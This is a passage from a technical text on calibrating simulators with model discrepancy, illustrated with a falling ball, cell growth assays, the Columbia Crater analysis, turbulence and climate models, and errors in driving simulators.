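Two functions are orthogonal when the integral of their product is zero. Here the discrepancy δ must be orthogonal to the simulator's gradient in θ, the change in output per unit change in the parameter. For the drag-free ball, the gradient with respect to g is t²/2, so the condition is ∫ t²δ(t) dt = 0.

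Plumlee restricts the Gaussian process to functions that meet this condition. Starting from an ordinary covariance function k, the restricted one is

k_θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀH⁻¹h(x′)

where h(x) is the covariance between the discrepancy at x and the integral above, and H is the variance of that integral. This is the rule that reduces an emulator's variance after a simulator run, with the orthogonality condition taking the place of the run. The subtraction removes the part of the discrepancy that a small change in θ could imitate. The rest of the calibration proceeds as in the Kennedy–O'Hagan method and gives a distribution for θ as well as corrected predictions.

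The extra computation comes from the integrals, which involve the simulator's gradient. The restricted covariance function depends on θ, as *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) points out, so the program has to update the function whenever it tries a new value of θ. *Orthogonal Gaussian process models* (2016) reports that some versions of the function are quick to evaluate. Among the fixes that change the discrepancy's prior or the fitting procedure, *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes this one as particularly appealing, because it separates the roles of model and discrepancy within a single Bayesian calibration.

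The condition can also hold at the wrong value, because the derivative is zero at every local minimum of the squared distance, not only at the lowest one (Overstall and McGree, 2022, *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models*). Gu and Wang (2017, *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*) avoid this by keeping an ordinary Gaussian process and adding a penalty on the discrepancy's overall squared size. Their method is a compromise between L2 calibration and the Kennedy–O'Hagan method.

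When θ is a physical constant, requiring orthogonality can exclude its true value. Drag always reduces the distance fallen, so with the true g the discrepancy is negative at all times and ∫ t²δ(t) dt can't be zero. A prior that requires a zero integral therefore excludes the correct description, in which g is 9.81 and drag accounts for the discrepancy. An analyst should use this method only if the user wants the closest-fitting θ.

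### Putting the unknown function inside the equations

To estimate a physical constant, the analyst has to add knowledge about what is missing. One way is to replace the doubtful term in the equations with an unknown function, instead of adding a discrepancy to the output. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, do this for the growth of cells in a dish:

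du/dt = r u f(u/K)

Here u is the density of cells, K is the highest density the dish can support, and r is the growth rate when cells are sparse. The crowding function f describes how growth slows as the dish fills. Biologists commonly assume the logistic form, f = 1 − u/K.

Browning and colleagues simulated scratch assays, in which an experimenter scrapes a strip through a layer of cells and watches the cells grow back. The simulated cells spread through space as they multiplied, but the data included only their average density. Two experiments had the same true r, 1 per day, and differed only in the width of the scratch and the initial density of the remaining cells. The table shows the estimates of r with 95 per cent intervals.

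| Crowding function | Measurements per time point | Wide scratch | Narrow scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5 | 0.67 (0.65 to 0.70) | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.92) |
| Logistic | 200 | 0.693 (0.689 to 0.697) | 0.913 (0.909 to 0.918) |
| Gaussian process | 5 | 0.93 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.88 (0.75 to 1.17) |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.05) | 1.04 (0.95 to 1.11) |

A biologist who used the logistic model would conclude that the two populations grew at different rates, and more data would only strengthen this false conclusion. In a related test without spatial structure, the wrong logistic model fitted the data almost as well as the flexible one. Someone who had run only one of the experiments would probably not have noticed that the logistic model was wrong.

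The flexible model gives a good estimate of r because it fixes f at 1 when the dish is empty and 0 when it is full. Without the first condition, doubling r and halving f would leave the equation unchanged, so r would again be unidentifiable. The method also needs data from the conditions that define the parameter. When Browning and colleagues started a population at half its maximum density, the estimate of r became very uncertain because the data included no measurements at low density. The logistic model gave a precise but wrong estimate from the same data.

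This approach suits a scientist who knows which term is in doubt. If the error is elsewhere, the unknown function may absorb it and take on a misleading shape. In the scratch assays, the function absorbed the effects of spatial structure, so Browning and colleagues call it an "effective" crowding function and don't treat it as a property of the cells.

### Measuring several responses

A second measured quantity that depends on the same parameter can also help, although it brings a discrepancy of its own. Suppose two responses are

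y₁ = θ + δ₁ and y₂ = 2θ + δ₂

and each discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1. With negligible measurement error and no other information about θ, the first response alone determines θ with a standard deviation of 1. If the discrepancies are independent, both responses together reduce this to 0.45.

The result depends heavily on how the discrepancies are related. If the same missing physics shifts both responses equally, subtracting the first from the second gives θ exactly. If it shifts the second response twice as much as the first, y₂ is twice y₁ and adds no information. Extra responses are therefore most useful when the parameter and the missing physics affect them in different proportions. The analyst needs some physical reason to believe that they do, because the algebra at the start of this section still applies, and for any θ some pair of discrepancies reproduces both responses.

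van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, tested the idea on artificial problems with known parameters. They used one Gaussian process for all the simulated and measured responses, and repeated each calibration 25 times. In one problem, the mean squared prediction error was between 0.40 and 0.47 with a single measured response and 0.22 with all three (using a common noise level for the experiments). One or two responses were enough for some parameters, while others needed all three. The error bars on the parameters did not improve consistently.

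They then calibrated a simulator of lithium-ion battery electrodes. It has six unknown parameters, and experimenters had measured three outputs at five discharge rates, three times each. With 383 simulator runs, the method produced a narrow distribution for some parameters, including the reaction-rate constant, but left others, such as electrical conductivity, weakly constrained. A simple fit that minimised prediction error passed closer to the measurements, but for one output its curve bent in the opposite direction to the experimental trend.

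An engineer could use such a result to decide what to measure next, and conductivity would be an obvious candidate. But nobody knew the true battery parameters, so the narrow distributions may be centred on wrong values. The calculation also approximates the distribution near the best fit and holds the Gaussian process's settings fixed, which can make the distribution too narrow. Van Beek and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to recover the true parameters.

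### History matching

An analyst may not need a single best value. History matching only rules out values of θ that the observations contradict. For an observation z, it calculates the implausibility

I(θ) = |z − E[η(θ)]| / √(V_em + V_δ + V_obs)

E[η(θ)] is the emulator's mean prediction, and the variances are those of the emulator, the discrepancy and the measurement. The usual cut-off of 3 comes from a theorem that at least 95 per cent of any continuous, single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

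Suppose the observation is 10, the emulator's mean is 7, and the emulator and measurement variances are 0.25 each. Without a discrepancy term, the implausibility is 3/√0.5 = 4.2 and the analyst rejects the parameter value. With a discrepancy variance of 1, the implausibility is 3/√1.5 = 2.4 and the analyst keeps it. The decision changes when the discrepancy variance passes 0.5, or a typical error of 0.7. The analyst can then ask whether the simulator could plausibly be wrong by that much.

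With several outputs, a common rule judges each value of θ by its largest implausibility, so the value must match every output. This is strict when there are many outputs. If the errors are normal and independent, the implausibility of a correct value has a 24 per cent chance of exceeding 3 on at least one of 100 outputs. After the first round, the analyst runs the simulator again in the remaining region, fits a more accurate emulator there and repeats the test.

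History matching can keep a value because it fits well or because the uncertainties are large, so being kept is weak evidence in a value's favour. The method gives no probabilities for the remaining values and does not resolve the ambiguity between θ and δ. But it keeps every value that the stated discrepancy allows, including very different ones, so an analyst can check whether a decision stays the same for all of them. If it does, the analyst does not need to find out which value is right.

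### Experiments on the simulator itself

The implausibility depends on the discrepancy variance V_δ, which the analyst has to supply. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) splits the discrepancy into two parts. Internal discrepancy comes from simplifications whose effects an analyst can measure by changing the simulator and rerunning it, and external discrepancy is everything else.

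Their suggested experiments include:

- varying parameters that the simulator normally holds fixed
- letting a constant drift over time or differ between places or groups
- adding a little random noise to the system's state at each step
- using a finer grid or a more careful solver
- changing the initial conditions, boundary conditions or outside forces.

The analyst chooses many combinations of changes to the simulator's simplifications, making each change as large as the real uncertainty about that simplification, and runs them all at one value of θ. The average shift in the output estimates the bias, and the spread gives the variance. The analyst repeats this at other values of θ and, if the results differ, fits an emulator to them. The simulator itself stays simple, but the analyst now knows roughly how much its simplifications affect the output.

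Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this on a predator-prey model with three unknown rates. Their "real" data came from a more complicated, random version of the model, in which the starting populations were slightly different and the rates changed with the season. They started with 750 runs and a cautious discrepancy of 15 per cent of the output. History matching against the first population peak left 60 runs. For each of these, they tried 200 combinations of altered starting populations and seasonal rates.

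The starting populations were the main source of discrepancy early on, but the seasonal changes were sometimes a larger source later. The total discrepancy was well below 15 per cent. The discrepancies were also strongly correlated between species and between times, so the error at the first peak helped predict the error at the second. Goldstein and colleagues used this to correct their forecasts of the second peak, bringing them closer to the true peak.

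The test was favourable because the experiments varied two of the main differences between the simulator and "reality". Such experiments can't measure the effects of processes that nobody has thought of, known processes that the simulator can't represent, or changes that the team had no time to test. Changing the time step, release height or starting speed in the drag-free ball program would never reveal drag. Goldstein and colleagues cover these omissions with the external part, which they set at a nominal 2 per cent of the output in the example. In a real application, that figure would need justification from expert judgement or from the simulator's past errors on similar systems.

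They argue that their approach avoids confounding θ with δ because the analyst assesses each source of uncertainty separately. This is true of the calculation, but the external part of the discrepancy still depends on judgement and, for the algebraic reason already given, can't be fully checked against the data. The approach helps by reducing the share of the discrepancy that the analyst has to guess.

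### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the user will do with the result.

| Purpose | Suitable method | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Predict between existing readings | Kennedy–O'Hagan calibration | Readings throughout the range of use |
| Run the simulator without a correction | L2 calibration, or least squares if readings are plentiful and evenly spread | The range of conditions and the weight of each |
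| Find the closest fit and correct the remaining error | Orthogonal Gaussian process | The simulator's gradient in θ |
| Estimate a physical constant | An unknown function inside the equations, or several responses | Physical knowledge of what is missing and how it acts |
| Narrow down many parameters of a slow simulator | History matching | A defensible discrepancy variance |

Goldstein and colleagues suggest using these methods in sequence. The user starts with history matching, then carefully assesses the discrepancy in the parameter region that history matching has not ruled out, and carries out a full Bayesian calibration there if they need probabilities for θ.

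Estimating a physical constant requires the most outside knowledge, so a separate experiment is often better. Dropping the ball in a vacuum chamber would remove the drag and let the engineer measure g directly. The engineer could then fix g at that value and use the original drops to study the discrepancy.

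## Predicting beyond the conditions that were tested

Suppose the engineer has fixed g at 9.81 m/s² and measured how far a ball falls in 2 seconds. The real ball falls 17.1 metres and the drag-free formula gives 19.6, so the discrepancy is −2.5 metres. The engineer now needs to predict how far the ball falls in 3.8 and 6 seconds, but has no measurements from drops that long.

A Gaussian process with a mean of zero, a correlation length of one second and a standard deviation of 3 metres has a correlation of 0.20 between 2 and 3.8 seconds. At 3.8 seconds it therefore predicts a discrepancy of −0.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.9 metres. The true discrepancy is −22.1 metres, more than seven standard deviations away. At six seconds the correlation is practically zero, so the prediction is the drag-free formula's value with a standard deviation of 3 metres, although that value is wrong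 by 85 metres.

The error bar comes almost entirely from the prior. If the engineer had chosen a standard deviation of 30 metres, the same single reading would have given a bar of 29 metres at 3.8 seconds, which would have covered the truth. Estimating the standard deviation from the readings doesn't solve this, because the readings come from conditions where the discrepancy is still small. The simple machine's prediction at high effort failed in the same way. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) warns that what analysts learn about a discrepancy in the calibration range may not apply elsewhere, and calls extrapolation with a Gaussian process emulator "inherently dangerous".

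Extending the trend can be worse. In short drops, the discrepancy grows roughly with the fourth power of time. If the engineer continues that curve from the two-second reading, the correction at six seconds is −204 metres, which puts the ball 27 metres above its release point.

### Columbia and the Crater program

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described the Crater analysis in its report that August.

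Crater calculates how deep a projectile penetrates the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_P^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers developed the equation in 1966 for micrometeoroids and later used tests with small pieces of ice and foam to adapt it to tiles.

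| | Tested or validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

Three of the five rows are within range, and the diameter is only three times the largest tested, but the volume is 400 times that of the largest test piece. If the projectile keeps its proportions, the equation predicts a depth proportional to its diameter. No test had shown that tiles behave this way under a large block. The test pieces had also struck single tiles, whereas a large block strikes several at once.

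Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. CAIB reports that the engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. First, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made in the calibration tests, so the engineers regarded it as conservative. They were assuming that because it overpredicted depth for three cubic inches of foam, it would also do so for 1,200. Second, the equation left out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. This was a physically sound reason to expect a shallower hole, but it didn't tell the engineers how much shallower.

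For the wing's leading edge, made of reinforced carbon, the team used a similar formula calibrated in 1984 with ice projectiles less than an inch in diameter. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the leading edge, the angle was 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that the foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation. Nobody ran another analysis of the leading edge, and the team never fully presented its assumptions to the mission's managers.

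The foam had critically damaged the leading edge, according to the board's findings as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The board also found Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for judging debris damage, so Crater's alarming result for the tiles was no better supported than the reassuring one for the leading edge. Because the calculation was so far outside its range, the engineers needed an observation. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to request them.

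### Putting the error inside the equations

For the falling ball, the engineer can add the unknown force to the equation of motion instead of correcting the distance afterwards. The table compares five predictions, four of them calibrated on the two-second reading alone. One uses the wrong drag law, with force proportional to speed, and another uses the right one, with force proportional to speed squared.

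| | Fall in 3.8 s | Fall in 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Real ball | 48.7 m | 91.9 m |
| Drag-free formula, no correction | 70.8 m | 176.6 m |
| Gaussian process added to the distance | 70.3 ± 2.9 m | 176.6 ± 3.0 m |
| Fourth-power curve added to the distance | 38.0 m | −27.5 m |
| Drag proportional to speed | 55.0 m | 120.2 m |
| Drag proportional to speed squared | 48.7 m | 91.9 m |

Even with the wrong drag law, the simulation's error is about 70% smaller than the drag-free formula's at both times, because the simulated ball still obeys Newton's second law and approaches a terminal speed. That terminal speed is wrong, 46 m/s instead of 20, so the error grows with time. The engineer could have detected this easily, because the two laws' predictions already differ by 15 centimetres after one second.

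Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, set out the general method. They write the reliable theory, such as conservation of mass, momentum and energy, as

R(u, τ; r) = 0

where u is the state of the system, r describes the situation, and τ is a quantity that the theory needs but doesn't supply, such as the stress in a material. An embedded model τ_m approximates it. The usual discrepancy term corrects the measured output y. If the decision depends on a different output q, for which there are no data, that correction gives no information about the error in q. Oliver and colleagues instead replace τ with τ_m + ε, where ε is a random error term, in every equation. Measurements of y then inform ε, and ε carries over into the prediction of q. The conservation laws still hold exactly for every value of ε.

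One example is a weight on a spring with a damper. The data are positions over time for masses of 1 and 2, and an engineer wants to predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5. The engineer knows the spring model is good and the damping model is doubtful, so they draw the damping coefficient from a distribution and calibrate its centre and spread. The spread describes how much the damping has to vary to reproduce the readings, so unlike the error bar on an ordinary parameter, it doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

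In one version of the example, the engineer also notices that the damper gets warm, which would change the viscosity of its fluid. All three weights start from the same stretch of the same spring, so the damper has no more energy to turn into heat with the heavy weight than with the light ones. When extrapolating to the heavy weight, the engineer can therefore argue that the damper will stay within the temperatures already tested. Someone who knew only that the damping model was wrong could not make this argument.

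*A Stochastic Operator Approach to Model Inadequacy with Applications to Contaminant Transport* (2017) applies the same idea to the spread of pollutants, placing a random error in the embedded model and leaving the conservation laws intact. A less intrusive option is to keep the simulator's equations and choose better inputs for the discrepancy. *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026), which concerns nuclear physics, makes the discrepancy a function of selected quantities that the simulator computes along the way, to reduce the risk of extrapolation. For the ball, speed would be a better input than time, because in a long drop the ball soon stops reaching new speeds.

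### Testing the parts before the whole

An embedded model has its own range of tested conditions, so it can be legitimate to extrapolate with the simulator that contains it. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building whose shape and loads may be new. The model of how its steel deforms depends only on local conditions such as strain and temperature. If these stay within the range of the material tests everywhere in the building, the engineer is extrapolating with the whole simulator but not with the steel model.

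The ball reaches 15 m/s after two seconds and 19 m/s after 3.8 seconds, so the longer drop involves speeds somewhat above those at which the drag law was tested. A wind-tunnel test up to 20 m/s would cover a drop of any length, because the ball never exceeds its terminal speed.

For this reason, engineers validate models of subsystems before the model of the complete system, as in the aerospace testing pyramid. Oliver and colleagues use the simple experiments at the bottom mainly to calibrate models, and those on larger assemblies mainly to test them. A model of the complete system can still fail after the models of all its parts have passed. For example, a material model may leave out a temperature effect that doesn't appear in room-temperature tests. An experiment on the complete system would reveal the omission only if its measurements were sensitive to the material model.

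Before relying on a prediction, the analyst needs to calculate which parameters and embedded models affect it most, and check that earlier tests were sensitive to them too. If a prediction depends strongly on a reaction rate that no experiment constrained, the simulator's agreement with all the data is little evidence that the prediction is right. After running the simulation, the analyst also needs to check whether it used any embedded model outside the range where that model was tested.

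A statement of the domain of validity should record these ranges for each embedded model, along with the combinations tested. Separate limits for each variable aren't enough, because a model tested with small, fast projectiles and large, slow ones may never have been tested with a large, fast one.

### Turbulence closures

Computing every eddy in the air around an aircraft takes too long for most design work, so engineers often solve equations for the average flow. Averaging the equations leaves an unknown term, the Reynolds stress, which represents the momentum that the eddies carry. Engineers approximate this term with an embedded model called a turbulence closure. The most common kind assumes that the stress depends directly on the local rate at which the average flow deforms. This assumption fails in several types of flow, including those that separate from a surface, and no choice of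 coefficients can fix it.

Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, trained a neural network on detailed simulations to predict a normalised form of the Reynolds stress. They built in symmetries so that rotating the coordinate axes doesn't change the physics. They also gave the network's adjustable curves probability distributions so that it returns an error bar with its prediction. They then compared its performance on flows similar to the training data with its performance on a geometry that was not in the training data.

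| | Similar flows | New geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 0.046 | 0.116 |
| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error of the intervals | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Physically impossible stresses | 0.09% | 4.35% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the share of values that the intervals should contain and the share they do contain. On the new geometry, the error was two and a half times as large, yet the stated uncertainty was slightly smaller. The part of the uncertainty meant to signal unfamiliar inputs rose in the right places, but by far too little. The error bars also became a much worse guide to which predictions were least accurate.

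The same study had more success with wind farms. A network trained on one six-turbine layout, inserted into the flow equations, reduced the error in wind speed behind the turbines by 72 per cent for a closer spacing and 91 per cent for a staggered layout. Both farms have the same wake physics as the training layout. A network trained on a single turbine, with no wakes running into one another, made clearly worse predictions of the stress correction for farms.

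The wind-speed figures also depend on information that a designer would lack, because Eidi and colleagues took the network's inputs from the detailed reference simulation of each new farm. Without that simulation, the solver would have to update the flow and the closure together until the two were consistent. Eidi and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Estimating the parameter in order to extrapolate

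Far from the data a discrepancy term has little effect, so the prediction depends on the simulator and its parameters. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, therefore try to recover the physical value of the parameter, θ_p, instead of the value that fits best. For a single parameter they write the difference between reality and a simulator run at any θ as

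δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θ_p) + (θ − θ_p)² ω(x, θ)

The first term, α, is the error that remains at the true parameter value. The second approximates, to first order, the error from using a wrong value, and the third adds the curvature that the second leaves out. All three unknown functions have Gaussian process priors, and a sampler estimates them together with θ_p. The prediction at a new condition is the simulator's output at θ_p plus α.

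As the previous section showed, such a split needs outside information. Li and Xiong provide it by fixing the integral of α over a region chosen for each parameter. They set the integral to zero unless the analyst has a better value. Zero defines θ_p as the value that makes the simulator's average over that region correct. This default can be wrong for the same reason as the orthogonality condition. Drag always shortens the fall, so for drops of up to two seconds the default would set g at 9.0. An analyst who knew the average loss from drag could enter it and get 9.81.

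They first tested the method on invented systems with known parameters. In one, with 11 readings, the mean squared error of the parameter estimate was 0.0001, compared with 0.004 without the curvature term, 0.24 for Kennedy–O'Hagan calibration and 0.62 for L2 calibration (which is designed to estimate a different value). The method's predictions outside the range of the data were also closer to the true system than those of L2 calibration.

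These tests are less convincing than they appear from the figures, because the true parameter value is always exactly in the middle of the allowed range. In the test just described, the full method's error did not shrink when the number of readings rose from 11 to 61, although the error without the curvature term fell by almost four fifths. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the central placement of the true value rather than from the readings. Repeating the tests with off-centre values would show whether it does.

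The industrial test is a real extrapolation, though it has no known true value. Mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print advanced chips, reflect less after heating. The simulator models this as diffusion between the mirror's layers, with two unknown parameters. Li and Xiong had 100 measurements from a lithography company, at temperatures from 250 to 500, but the published data were modified because the originals are confidential. They calibrated five methods on the data up to 400 and predicted the reflectance at higher temperatures.

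| Method | Root mean square error | Share of results inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong's full method | 0.011 | 100% |
| The same without the curvature term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian projected calibration (a relative of L2) | 0.113 | 0% |

The full method has less than half the error of the next best, and its intervals are, if anything, too wide. The orthogonal and projected methods had both given narrow distributions for the parameters, so a narrow distribution did not indicate how well a method would extrapolate. But these results come from only one division of one altered data set. The simulator also leaves out abrupt structural changes that can occur as stress in the layers is released. If such a change began only at 550, neither the calibration data nor the test data would show it.

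### Climate projections

Climate models solve conservation equations for the atmosphere and ocean on a grid that is usually too coarse to represent individual clouds. Modellers represent convection and other small-scale processes with embedded models, which Smyl counts among the major sources of error in both weather and climate simulation. Weather forecasters can handle this error by adding random disturbances to the simulated atmosphere and correcting it with new observations. They soon learn whether the disturbances were the right size, but nobody can yet make that check for a projection of the climate in 2080.

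Modellers tune uncertain parameters so that the simulated climate resembles the observed one, but errors that offset each other can remain after tuning. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 units of heating. In one model, air pollution has cancelled 0.6 of them and each remaining unit warms the planet by 0.5°C. In another, pollution has cancelled 1.5 units and each remaining unit causes 0.8°C of warming. Both reproduce a past warming of 1.2°C. If greenhouse heating rises to 5 units and the pollution disappears, the first model predicts 2.5°C of warming and the second predicts 4.0°C.

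Scientists run many models to see how much such assumptions matter. The spread of the results is useful, but it leaves out any error the models share, which can arise because modelling groups share code, approximations and the observations they tune to. If each of 30 models has an error with a standard deviation of 1°C and the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.18°C. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 0.72°C, and adding more models of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.71°C. In that case, the spread of the models and the error they share would each be about 0.7°C, but comparing the models would reveal only the spread.

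Past climate projections have nevertheless been fairly accurate. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences. This comparison tests prediction beyond the data, but only for global average temperature and for less warming than in many projections for this century.

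### Learned weather and climate models

Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now make very good forecasts, so researchers have tested whether they can predict events missing from their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of one such model, FourCastNet. The model could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, but its general forecasts were as accurate as before, so an average score over ordinary weather would not have revealed the failure. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, so it had learned something from strong storms elsewhere.

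*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of real record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European weather centre's conventional model had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three leading learned models at the time. The learned models tended to underestimate how far the new records exceeded the old ones.

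A warmer climate is a harder test because the whole distribution of weather shifts. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale air flow with a neural network for smaller processes. Its developers, Kochkov and colleagues (2024), reported in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* that it simulated several decades of recent climate realistically but did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The solver's equations would still apply, but the network would receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

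### How far to trust physical structure

The argument for physical structure is that conservation laws have held in every condition anyone has tested, whereas a correction fitted to data is supported only near that data. Structure also rules out absurd results, such as a dropped ball that rises, and lets engineers test the doubtful parts separately. The records test and the past climate projections both suggest that physical structure helps in practice.

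The argument against this approach is that the doubtful parts of a model often determine the prediction. Building symmetries into the turbulence network didn't make its stresses accurate on a new geometry. An embedded model can also fail suddenly when the physics changes. For example, at a high enough speed, the flow around a smooth ball changes pattern and the ball's drag coefficient drops by more than half, so a drag law fitted at lower speeds would be badly wrong. Oliver and colleagues concede that their procedure can't detect an unrecognised phenomenon if the test measurements are insensitive to it.

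Physical variables can also make a formula seem more reliable than it is. Crater included density, strength and speed, but its constant was empirical and it was validated with small projectiles. Physical structure justifies extrapolation only when the laws are well established and every embedded model stays within its tested range. When one of those models leaves that range, the engineer should test that part under the new conditions, or treat the error as unknown and choose an option that would still be acceptable if the prediction were badly wrong.

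## How driving and robot simulators deviate, component by component

A driving simulator combines separate models of the car, its sensors, the other road users and sometimes the onboard computer. Each has its own discrepancy and its own range of conditions in which it has been tested. Together they supply the inputs to the system under test, which is the driving software or robot controller. The system's reactions feed back into the simulation, so an error in one model can change everything that happens afterwards.

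### What a closed-loop test adds

In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the driving software and compare the path it plans with the path the human driver took. The software's decisions don't affect the data it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car according to each command and generates new sensor data from the new position. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes that planning errors accumulate in closed-loop tests, and that planners with good open-loop results can still collide.

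The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between planned and recorded positions, and it can score a dangerous plan better than a safer one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), which introduces a driving-simulation contest, gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in its lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 metres from the recorded positions, while one that swerves 1.8 metres and leaves the road is on average only 0.90 metres away.

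Better open-loop scores follow each plan for a few seconds and penalise collisions and leaving the road. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), one such score correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop results. The study suggests that the remaining disagreement comes from small deviations that grow, but it did not test this separately. For example, a slight hesitation doesn't lower the score over four seconds, but on a route of several minutes it can make the car miss a green light.

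Feedback can shrink errors as well as amplify them. Suppose a sensor error pushes a car 10 centimetres further off course every second. If the controller removes 60 per cent of the existing offset each second, the car settles about 17 centimetres from the centre of its lane. If a badly tuned controller instead adds 20 per cent to the existing offset each second, the car is 2.6 metres off centre after ten seconds. A simulated car that responds faster than the real one can make a controller look stable when it isn't, as the X-43A's stiff actuator model did.

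Errors in the physics matter most when the car needs all the force its tyres can supply. Under full braking, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed and μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when its software orders full braking, with an obstacle 27 metres ahead. The simulator uses a friction of 0.8, but the real value is 0.7.

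| | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, friction 0.8 | 25.5 m | Stops 1.5 m short |
| Real road, friction 0.7 | 29.1 m | Hits the obstacle at 5.4 m/s |
| Friction 0.8, brakes respond 0.1 s late | 27.5 m | Hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s |

If the simulator overstates friction by a seventh, the simulated car passes a test in which the real car would hit the obstacle at 19 km/h. Leaving out a delay of a tenth of a second would also hide a collision. But if the software detects the obstacle 45 metres away and brakes at 5 m/s², the car stops in 40 metres with either friction value, because both allow that much braking. Gentle braking tests would therefore not reveal the friction error, however many were run.

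### Vehicle dynamics

Simple vehicle models treat the two wheels on an axle as one, ignore how weight shifts between tyres in a bend, or let a tyre's sideways force grow without limit as it slips. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such simplifications in closed loop, using data from an autonomous race car that lapped the Monza circuit at up to 267 km/h. They ran the same control software with the same target path 30 times in each of several simulated cars, and compared the largest sideways deviation from the path with the real car's.

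| Simulated car | Average error in the largest deviation |
|---|---|
| Detailed baseline model | about 0.1 m |
| Baseline without actuator delays | about 0.1 m |
| Baseline without weight shift between tyres | about 0.2 m |
| Simplified tyres, or one wheel per axle | 0.3 to 0.4 m (over 40%) |

Nearly all the models tended to predict smaller deviations than the real car showed, so they made the controller look better than it was. The team had fitted the baseline's tyre parameters to make its closed-loop behaviour match recorded data, so its good result isn't an independent test. The real car's figure comes from a single lap.

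The team then repeated the lap at different speeds and compared every model with the baseline. Near the car's limit, reducing tyre grip by 10 per cent changed the result over 18 times as much as any simplification did, but at low accelerations it mattered less than any of them. The braking example followed the same pattern, which suggests that engineers should measure the tyres and the road before they add detail to the suspension.

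A simulator can also reproduce a car's path but get the forces wrong. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compared the widely used driving simulator CARLA with a real Mini Cooper on a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The real car turned 179 and 171 degrees in two attempts, and successful simulated cars turned 182 degrees on average. But the peak sideways acceleration was 17.0 m/s² in those simulations, against 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² on the real car, and the simulated car's body rolled only about a tenth as far.

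Speed accounts for part of the difference. In one set of runs, the simulated cars reached 12.8 m/s and the real one 5.6 m/s, which on the same curve would raise the sideways acceleration about fivefold. But the simulated cars rolled less than the real one, although a faster turn should make the body roll more, and the highest simulated acceleration, about 4.9 g, is more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. An engineer could use these simulations to study whether the car completes its turn, but not whether it might roll over.

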